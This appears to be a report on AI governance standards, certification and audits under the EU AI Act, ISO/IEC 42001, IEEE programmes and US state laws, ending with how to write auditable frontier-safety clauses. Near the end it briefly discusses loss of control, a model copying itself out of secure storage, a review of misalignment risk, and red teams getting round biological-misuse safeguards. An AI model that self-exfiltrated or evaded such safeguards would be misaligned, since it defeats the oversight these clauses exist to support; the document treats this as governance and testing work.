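A notified body can do more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Under Annex VII of the Act, it assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can access training and test data where relevant, and must carry out tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can access the model only after other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.

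Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker of a product with a high-risk AI component still follows the procedure in the product law, but the assessment must now include the AI Act's requirements for the system and for quality management. Suppose a toy law lets makers assess their own toys if they apply harmonised toy standards. The maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component can do this only if it also applies AI standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Adding AI doesn't by itself force the maker to hire a third party, but the maker may have to hire one until the AI standards are complete.

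The Omnibus also makes the AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems, including many that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission will delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. In other cases, a provider of biometric systems can generally choose any notified body. But for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public authority acts as the notified body.

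### How many notified bodies are there?

The AIQI Consortium was not aware of any notified bodies under the AI Act when it wrote its undated FAQ, which was online by January 2026. It said most member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would designate these bodies. The European Commission also reported delays in designating assessment bodies when it proposed the Omnibus, and the final law cites delays in setting up national frameworks as one reason for its changes. The number of notified bodies could rise quickly once the authorities are in place, and the Commission lists new designations in its NANDO database.

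The Omnibus should help with a shortage of assessment bodies. A body can make a single application under the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A shortage would therefore affect biometric systems most, because their providers can't rely on an existing product law.

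The Commission also asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard on conformity assessment, which could make different assessors' work more consistent. JTC 21 has not completed it, and by October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard for the Act, EN 18286. Until the conformity assessment standard is ready, notified bodies have to work out many details from the Act's annexes and general assessment standards.

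### IEEE CertifAIEd

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE SA's CertifAIEd programme assesses a particular AI system against ethical criteria, with separate sets for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An authorised assessor first examines the system's purpose and ethical risks to decide which criteria apply. The firm then supplies evidence for each criterion, the assessor evaluates it, and a certifier reviews the result before the system can carry the CertifAIEd mark.

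An assessor applying the bias criteria to the hiring software would ask which groups it could disadvantage and how the firm had tested for this. The firm's comparison of women and men would be relevant evidence, but the assessor could ask why the firm had not also compared age groups. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask this too, but might spend most of the audit on other parts of the organisation.

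The result is also easier for customers to interpret, because it concerns the product they are buying. However, much of the evidence can still be the firm's own documents, and criteria that have to suit many kinds of AI can't include a specific limit for bias in hiring. The assessor has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, so two assessors might disagree. The mark doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. Only cited harmonised standards and a few alternatives, such as common specifications, do that, and IEEE's criteria are not among them.

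### Do audits work?

The best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Each plant had to hire an independent auditor to measure its pollution and report it to the regulator.

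The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for a different system, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If every reported violation was real, auditors missed 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

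This is strong evidence that the way auditors are selected and paid can corrupt an audit, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the difference. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. For example, paying auditors centrally might achieve little if nobody repeated their measurements.

The finding applies only partly to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 certification bodies face the same basic incentive, but accredited ones undergo regular checks and have a reputation to protect, so it would be unreasonable to assume that they miss nearly 90% of failures. However, leniency could be harder to detect than in Gujarat. A second person can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but it is much harder to prove that an auditor was wrong to accept a weak risk assessment.

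Accreditation is also a weaker check than the repeat measurements were. An accreditation assessor who watches an audit can see whether the auditors follow the procedure, but the auditors know the assessor is watching. The arrangement for the AI Office adopts another part of the Gujarat reform, because the Commission will entrust the work to the notified body. But the provider still pays that body directly, and the Omnibus doesn't require a second body to repeat a sample of the tests.

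Evidence from New York City is more directly relevant but less conclusive. In July 2023, the city began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

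*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 student investigators, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had therefore published an audit that the investigators could find.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and outsiders usually can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result, and then conclude that the law doesn't apply.

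The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were unconfirmed, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were too superficial.

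The New York studies measure whether employers published audits and whether the city enforced the law, but not whether the audits detected bias. Their main lesson for the AI Act is about self-assessment. The hiring firm will also be the first to decide whether its software is high-risk under the Act, and rejected applicants will rarely know enough to complain. European authorities have broader powers to demand documents, but they will have to use them without waiting for complaints. The lesson applies less to ISO/IEC 42001, because firms volunteer for certification and usually want people to know about it.

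Nobody seems to have tested AI audits with an experiment like the one in Gujarat. An accreditation body could start small by giving the same anonymised file to 20 audit teams and comparing their verdicts. If ten passed the hiring firm and ten failed it, the committee would know its requirements were not yet auditable.

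## Who uses the standards and why

Even a good audit only affects firms that adopt the standard. Nobody knows exactly how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the users of IEEE's standards are even harder to count. Most of the evidence on why firms adopt these standards comes from the firms themselves or from companies that sell audits, training and advice.

### How many certificates?

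A figure of about 350 certified organisations in mid-2026 circulates online. NovelVista, which sells training courses, attributes it to unnamed "industry compilations" and adds that ISO keeps no official worldwide count. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology firm Aventra Group, puts the number at "fewer than 400" in October 2026, also without citing a source. The two figures may share a source, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

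Earlier claims are also hard to reconcile. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced in January 2026 that it had been among the first 100 organisations to obtain a certificate. But AI Era's web page *ISO/IEC 42001* reports more than 100 certified organisations within 18 months of the standard's publication, or by June 2025. Both claims can be true only if BCG obtained its certificate months before announcing it.

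Official sources do not settle the matter. ISO surveys certificates for its main management system standards every year, but the 16 standards in Global STD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), do not include ISO/IEC 42001. The international database IAF CertSearch collects accredited certificates, but it has gaps. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not object if certification bodies do not use the database. It also warns them that uploading certificates voluntarily may break accreditation law.

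The figure of 350 is therefore untraced, and the true number could be much higher. It is still small compared with the totals for older standards. In the 2024 survey, ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had 96,709 valid certificates, and ISO 9001, on quality, had 1,474,118. Even if 3,500 organisations held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, ten times the untraced figure, that would be less than 4% of the total for information security.

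This doesn't mean the standard is failing. ISMS-AC (2026), a Japanese accreditation body, has counted the organisations certified under its information security scheme since 2002. There were 144 at the end of the first fiscal year, 2,168 after five years, and 8,470 by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

A shortage of accredited certification bodies may also have slowed adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. ISMS-AC opened its AI scheme in July 2025 and accredited its first two certification bodies in January 2026. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four by September 2026. Yet BSI, which gained British and Dutch accreditation for the standard in November 2025, already described AI certification as "becoming crowded", perhaps because it was counting certification bodies without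 accreditation.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider with an accredited certificate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed in January 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) calls Anthropic's certificate the first of its kind, but AWS announced its own earlier. The handbook also lists IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore.

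A list of names is not much use to a customer, because each certificate has its own scope. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who work for the audit firm Schellman, explain in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that a firm certifies "a very explicit scope", including its role and the names of the AI systems. Some scopes are more explicit than others, as the certificate of the Danish company Auditdata (2026) illustrates. The last column of the table gives examples of what a customer might wrongly assume.

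| Organisation | What the certificate covers | What a customer should not assume |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, November 2024 | Four services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (a workplace assistant), Textract (reading documents) and Transcribe (turning speech into text) | That it covers every AWS service, such as Rekognition, which analyses faces |
| Microsoft, according to AI Era | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software | That it covers GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, which Microsoft planned to add later |
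| Auditdata, April 2026 | The company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes | That an auditor examined particular AI features in its products |

Auditdata's certificate does not name any AI system. It includes a warning, required by the audit rules, that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. This is mildly reassuring about how AWS manages the four services, but the auditors did not have to test what those services produce. Anthropic's certificate is likewise evidence that the company has a working management system, but a customer who wants to know how Claude behaves needs other evidence.

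Many certificate holders use AI rather than develop it. Manimbo and Sigman mention law firms, advertising agencies and makers of medical devices as well as AI developers. The Australian law firm Clayton Utz obtained a certificate in June 2026 (So, *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first*, 2026). For these firms, a certificate mostly concerns how staff choose, use and supervise other companies' AI systems.

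### Little sign of the IEEE standards in use

IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7010 have few documented uses beyond the fictional examples for the first and the forest restoration example for the second. There seems to be little public evidence that a company changed a product because of either standard, or that a buyer required one in a contract. Their use may be wider than documented, since anyone can download them for free and apply them without telling anybody.

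This is especially disappointing for IEEE 7001, because a hospital could easily use its levels in a contract. A clause such as "The robot shall reach level 4 for accident investigators" would give suppliers a clear target and save the hospital from writing its own requirements for logs.

### What firms hope to gain

Suppliers hope that a certificate will shorten the checks customers make before buying. A large company's legal and security staff often send software suppliers long questionnaires, which now include questions about AI. According to Aventra's press release, its certificate lets customers "entirely bypass" reviews that take months.

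That is an exaggeration. A company buying software from the invented hiring firm would still need to check that the certificate covered the ranking software, ask what risks the firm accepts, and find out whether the software discriminates. A more modest claim is plausible, since buyers can use one certificate to answer many standard questions about policies and responsibilities. Manimbo and Sigman report that companies with visible AI governance see faster adoption by customers and "reduced friction in sales cycles", but they give no figures, and Schellman sells the audits. Comparing how long certified and uncertified suppliers wait for approval would provide much better evidence.

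Consulting firms have another reason to use the standards, because they can sell what they learn. KPMG (2026), whose Canadian firm obtained its certificate in August, says it gained practical experience to share with clients. It also cites its own survey, in which 82% of Canadian business leaders said worries about data security, privacy and risk were making them pause or slow parts of their AI strategy. The survey suggests that many buyers want reassurance, but it isn't evidence that a certificate would satisfy them.

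The best general evidence on motives comes from a survey about standards of all kinds, rather than AI standards specifically. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises the 861 responses, many of them from small or European organisations. Respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, and also cited regulation and suppliers' requirements as reasons for everyday use. They probably view standards more favourably than most managers do, since they answered a survey about them.

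Public procurement is already a reason to get certified in information security. ISMS-AC lists meeting tender conditions among the benefits of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but does not list it in its slides on ISO/IEC 42001. Manimbo and Sigman expect the US government to add requirements for its suppliers, and describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a foundation for meeting them. So far, adopting ISO/IEC 42001 seems to be more a way to prepare for possible future contracts than to win current ones.

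Insurers' use of the standards is even more speculative. An insurer would have good reason to charge certified firms less if they made fewer or smaller claims. To find out whether they do, it would need several years of claims data from certified and uncertified firms with similar AI systems. Insurers have had little time to collect such data, since AWS announced its certificate only in November 2024.

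Finally, some firms want to prepare for the AI Act. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, promotes the standard as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17, and as a source of legal certainty. Preparing for the Act is a sound reason for the hiring firm to adopt EN 18286, which can bring a presumption of conformity once cited. It is a weaker reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such effect, although the firm could reuse some of the work.

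### The NIST framework and US state laws

In the United States, the main alternative to ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023 and offers it for free. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibilities and build a culture that takes risks seriously.
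- **Map:** establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

The hiring firm could recognise under Map that its software might disadvantage applicants with career breaks, test for this under Measure, and decide under Manage whether to delay a release. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

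NIST's framework is voluntary and contains suggested outcomes instead of "shall" clauses. NIST does not certify firms against it, so a claim to follow it is hard to check. Some state legislators have nevertheless given the framework a role in their laws, and sometimes ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

| Law | Role of a recognised framework | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Deployers had to run a risk management programme in line with one, and following one could support a legal defence | No, legislators repealed it before its main duties applied |
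| Colorado's 2026 act | None | Not yet, its duties are due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas's 2025 act | Following one can protect a firm that discovers its own violation | Yes |
| Montana's 2025 act | Organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure must have a risk management framework that considers external standards | Yes |

California's law on the most capable models requires developers only to disclose how far they use recognised standards. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc describes a similar disclosure rule in New York and several bills that would go further. One of them, in Washington State, would presume that a firm complied with the law if it followed either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, much like the EU's presumption of conformity.

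#### Colorado's vanished defence

Colorado's original act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also offered an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts. The extract from the act published by IRMI shows that, to use this defence, a firm had to discover and cure the violation itself and comply with a recognised framework. The act named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

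In February 2026, Manimbo and Sigman still presented this "potential safe harbor" as a notable benefit of ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators had already postponed the act's duties until June, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), critics found the old act too complex and burdensome, industry pushed back, and the AI company xAI sued to block it. The law firm warned that the lawsuit could delay the new act too.

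The new law drops the risk management programmes and impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must instead give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must notify people when they use the technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

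This may well be an improvement for a rejected job applicant, because an explanation and a human review are more useful than a risk management file the applicant will never see. They are also easy to audit, since an auditor can check whether a notice went out within 30 days. But the new act gives the hiring firm no legal reason to seek a certificate. A firm that bought one mainly for the Colorado defence would have wasted much of its money.

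#### Texas's narrow protection

The Texas act took effect on 1 January 2026, as Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* notes. Fryc describes it as offering a defence to firms that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. Under the narrower wording of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a firm avoids liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard would presumably qualify as a recognised framework.

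Suppose that in Texas, the hiring firm's software gives low ranks to women with career breaks. The act bans AI that a firm develops or deploys with the intent to discriminate, and a worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove intent. If the firm didn't intend the result, it probably hasn't violated the act and needs no defence.

Even a firm that has violated the act can often avoid liability without a framework. It isn't liable if it discovers the violation through testing, through feedback from a customer or anyone else, or by following a state agency's guidelines. The attorney general also can't sue if the firm cures the violation within 60 days of notice and documents what it did. The framework therefore helps only in the rare case that an internal review finds a violation that the firm can't cure and hasn't discovered in any of these other ways. The penalty for a violation that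 can't be cured is $80,000 to $200,000, so the protection has some value, but hardly enough to justify a certificate by itself.

#### Standards as evidence in court

A firm may also adopt a standard in case somebody sues it. US courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, even if no law requires them. Fryc argues that courts already use frameworks such as NIST's to define reasonable care, but the decisions Fryc cites on industry standards date from 1994 to 2021, before NIST published its AI framework. It seems reasonable to predict from these decisions that courts will use AI frameworks this way, but they don't show that courts already do.

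Conforming to a standard isn't a complete defence either. Fryc cites *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008) as a case where a manufacturer followed industry standards but knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people or remedy it. A certified firm could face the same problem. If the hiring firm recorded the risk to women with career breaks, accepted it and told nobody, a claimant's lawyer could use the risk assessment as evidence that the firm knew, although such documents can also help a firm show it took care.

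### Does cost or legal effect explain the pattern?

Firms seem to have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 more widely than IEEE 7001 or IEEE 7010. A firm can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 while choosing its own limits on risk, whereas the two IEEE standards call for evidence about the product or its users. The difference in adoption may be smaller than it looks, because firms advertise certificates, while a maker that used IEEE 7010 to improve a chatbot might never mention it. But if buyers valued a transparency level or a wellbeing assessment as much as a certificate, makers would presumably advertise those too.

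The standards' legal effects explain little of their uptake so far. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity in the EU, Colorado repealed its defence before anyone could use it, and the protection in Texas is narrow. Firms may still have adopted the standards because of what they expected the law to become, as Schellman's marketing encouraged them to do.

Cost is a better explanation, at least for the difference from wellbeing testing. At the audit times estimated for the hiring firm, an initial audit and two surveillance audits would take about 10.2 + 3.4 + 3.4 = 17 auditor days over three years. As an illustration, if auditors charged €1,500 a day and an employee who costs €80,000 a year spent six months preparing, the audits would cost €25,500 and the preparation €40,000, for a total of €65,500.

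By comparison, the trial that could detect a 0.1-point change in life satisfaction needed about 6,300 people in each of two groups. Paying each of them €15 would cost €189,000 for a single product, excluding staff time, and the maker might have to repeat the trial when it changed the model.

Firms that already hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can save a good deal on ISO/IEC 42001. Manimbo and Sigman explain that these firms can adapt their existing risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews, and cover both standards in some of the same meetings. If this halved the hiring firm's preparation costs, it would save €20,000, nearly as much as the audits cost. BSI, a certification body, promotes ISO/IEC 42001 to its information security clients as the logical next step. Aventra combined its AI certificate with its existing security certifications. There are nearly 100,000 information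 security certificates in the world, which gives ISO/IEC 42001 a ready market that the IEEE standards lack.

However, IEEE 7001 is hard to find in use even though the document is free and a maker can reach its lowest level for users by writing a decent manual. This is probably because few buyers ask for it. A purchasing department that has accepted ISO certificates for decades knows what to do with another one, but it would have to learn what "level 3 for investigators" means before asking for that.

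This suggests that a more demanding standard could spread if it came with a certificate that buyers recognised. Manimbo and Sigman describe one attempt, a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act, but adds technical evaluation and testing of the agents themselves. Its uptake would help show whether buyers will pay for evidence about a system as well as about its maker.

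EN 18286 should be a better test of whether legal effect drives adoption, because it demands more than ISO/IEC 42001 in several areas and few buyers outside Europe have a reason to ask for it. If legal effect matters most, many providers of high-risk systems are likely to adopt it anyway before their duties start in December 2027. Adoption will be hard to count, because most of these providers will assess themselves and need no certificate.

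## Writing a frontier-safety requirement as an auditable clause

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that trains the most capable AI models decides for itself which risks to accept, as the invented hiring firm does. That freedom is harder to defend when the possible harm comes from a biological weapon rather than an unfair shortlist. A frontier-safety requirement would have to prevent severe harm from general-purpose models, which answer questions and carry out tasks on almost any subject. The closest existing texts to such a requirement are a European code of practice and developers' own safety frameworks.

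### A code and a dozen company frameworks

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate that risk, but gives little detail on how. The European Commission appointed independent experts to provide that detail. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in ten commitments, each divided into one or more measures. Most measures begin "Signatories will". ISO and IEC don't use "will" for requirements, but it works like "shall" for companies that have signed the Code.

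Signing the Code is voluntary and brings less legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The AI Office can still enforce the underlying duties. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

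The Code's third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators and gave providers more room to choose how to meet its aims, as LexisNexis reported at the time. The Code might otherwise have contained more numbers. IEEE's wellbeing project also dropped its common measures late in drafting.

Developers' own frameworks are older than the Code. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The Code now requires each signatory to have such a document, and in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

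A company can change what an auditor has to check by rewriting its own framework. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but the company had added stricter safeguards and reassessed it. An auditor could have compared the test results, the safeguards and the deployment date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. An auditor would probably spend more time on the company's reasoning and less on whether it had followed a fixed rule.

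GovAI cautiously defends the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Both could be right, and in either case a requirement is weak if the company that wrote it can withdraw it, even if the wording is precise.

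### One commitment in five parts

The Code's fourth commitment comes closest to a rule about when to hold back a model. It requires a provider to decide whether the risks are acceptable and to proceed only if they are. An auditor applying it has to follow five parts through the Code, each of which leaves something for the provider to specify.

| Part | What the Code requires | What the provider decides |
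|---|---|---|
| Risk | Always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation | The scenarios to examine |
| Capability threshold | Set measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| Evaluation | Use state-of-the-art tests, some of them open-ended | Which tests to run, and what result counts as reaching a tier |
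| Safeguard | Use measures that are "sufficiently robust" against attempts to get round them | Which measures to use, and what is sufficient |
| Decision | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable after adding a safety margin. Otherwise, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again | What is acceptable, and how large the margin is |

This requirement is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in two ways. A provider can't leave biological weapons off its list of risks, and it can't record an unacceptable risk and then proceed anyway. The provider must therefore act on its decision as well as document it, which many documentation clauses don't require.

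The safeguard is the weakest part. "Sufficiently robust" is almost the same phrase as "sufficiently strong", which ISO/IEC give as an example of wording to avoid. The Code defines "appropriate", a word it uses throughout, but one way to be appropriate is to follow "best practice", which it defines as whatever providers of these models accept as best. If all of them used the same weak test, that test would count as best practice. For evaluations, the Code sets the higher bar of the "state of the art", meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology. An outsider has a better chance of judging that because much of the research is public.

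The link between tiers and safeguards is also loosely specified. A provider's framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, recommends mapping each capability threshold to a named response. Without that mapping, an auditor could tell that a model had reached a tier but not which safeguard should have been in place.

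Other parts of the Code are already precise. Providers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, including when a model copies itself out of secure storage. For their most capable models, they must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An auditor could use even this small number of samples to check whether a test resembled the provider's description.

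### From a vague duty to a checklist

The eighth commitment shows how drafters can make a vague duty checkable. Under Measure 8.1, providers must "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risks at all levels of the organisation. Almost any organisation chart would satisfy that wording alone, so the Code adds four conditions. A provider that meets all four is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. The last column of the table gives examples of evidence.

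| Responsibility | Condition for the presumption | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management | The committee's mandate and minutes |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities such as research or products manage the risks those activities create, and assign duties to managers below them | Job descriptions and a list of the managers |
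| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors risk management | The executive's other duties, and the risk assessments |
| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or another independent body whether the measures are adequate | Audit reports and the board's responses |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It first interprets the measure as a lawyer would, from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the duty. It then relates the measure to best practices in other safety-critical industries. Finally, it turns the legal interpretation and the best practices into priorities for providers and a detailed checklist.

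The condition on monitoring is the easiest to audit. If the executive who monitors risk also runs product development, the condition fails, and two auditors are unlikely to disagree. The condition on assurance is less useful because it includes the sentence "The Signatories' internal assurance activities are appropriate." An auditor would need the checklist, or something like it, to decide what counts as appropriate.

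A provider that fails a condition doesn't necessarily breach the measure, though. The conditions describe one safe way to comply, and a provider with a different structure can argue that its responsibilities are just as clear. An auditor can therefore confirm compliance much more easily than a breach. The method also worked because other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and anyone with access to a company can see whether it has them. Nobody has comparable experience of measuring how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

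### Three clauses about biological weapons

Suppose a committee wanted to make this sentence auditable: "The model shall not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon." It correctly uses "shall", but it gives no criterion for "serious" and doesn't specify whether "someone" is a beginner or an experienced biologist. "Help" needs a point of comparison, because a person could also get help from a library. The sentence also covers every conversation the model has, which is the same problem as "always" in IEEE's transparency principle.

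The clauses below illustrate three of the kinds a committee can choose from, and their numbers are arbitrary. Specialists would need to write the details of a real standard, some of which would be unsafe to publish.

| Kind | Illustrative clause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | The developer shall give an executive who does not run research or products the power to stop any release because of biological risk, and shall release no model without that executive's signed decision. | The appointment, the permissions in the release system, and the dated decisions |
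| Process | Before each release, the developer shall fix a capability threshold in writing, test the model against it with the safeguards switched off, and have an independent team try to get round the safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold and the team succeeds, the developer shall not release it. | The dated threshold, test logs for the released version, the team's report, and the release date |
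| Performance | In a trial on harmless stand-in tasks, people without specialist training who use the model shall succeed at most five percentage points more often than people who use only a search engine. | The results of the trial, or a repeat of it |

An auditor could check the organisational clause today by testing whether the release system blocks a release that lacks the executive's approval. But an executive who approved everything would satisfy the clause, so an auditor should also read the reasons for a few decisions, particularly close ones.

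Most of the process clause is auditable today too, because a signatory to the Code has to document how it ran its evaluations, what the results were, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The auditor could check the dates and versions, as with the hiring firm's test plan. But the clause doesn't define "succeeds." A committee could define it by having specialists rate the answers the team obtained, without knowing which model produced them, and by setting a score that counts as success. The auditor would need similar specialists to judge whether that score made sense.

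The independent team's report is valuable only if the team had enough access and freedom. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But an auditor can't rely on a company leaving its veto unused, because the auditor couldn't read a review that the company had blocked. METR expects different terms in future.

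The Code is stricter about outside testing after release. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed. Providers' disclosure procedures normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The illustrative process clause should include a similar limit.

An auditor couldn't yet use the performance clause to determine whether a model was safe, first because the trial would need many participants. Suppose 10% of people can complete the tasks with a search engine, and the model doesn't raise that share. The developer would need about 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any increase was below five percentage points. With 50 people in each group, this harmless model would pass only about one time in five. A large developer could afford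 the bigger trial, but perhaps not for every update.

The stand-in tasks are a second difficulty. If they are harmless, they may never trigger the model's safeguards, so the trial measures what the model could do without them. Tasks that would trigger the safeguards are closer to the knowledge the clause is supposed to protect. A committee could measure the safeguards separately, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found in June 2026 that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

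The need to keep some test questions secret creates a further problem for a standard. Normally, anyone can buy a standard and repeat its tests, but a published set of questions about biological weapons could inform an attacker, and developers could train their models on it. An authority might instead keep the questions private and run the test itself. The AI Office has taken a step in that direction. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI.

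### What a passed test can establish

A tester can show that a model is able to give dangerous help by getting it to do so. Failed attempts don't show that it can't, because a better question, a longer conversation or a new tool might have succeeded.

Statistics can limit this uncertainty, but only for attempts like those in the test. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get round the safeguards and all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If people made 100,000 similar attempts after the release, as many as 300 might succeed. To bring the upper limit down to one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row. Real attackers also learn from each other, so their later attempts may be better than anything in the test.

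The result of a capability test also depends on how much effort the testers put into getting the model to succeed. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
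| 200 | 98% |

With a threshold of 20%, the developer could report that the same model was safely below it after ten attempts and well above it after 50. Giving the model a search engine, specialised software or more time to reason could also change the result. An auditable clause therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time, or at least require the developer to report them.

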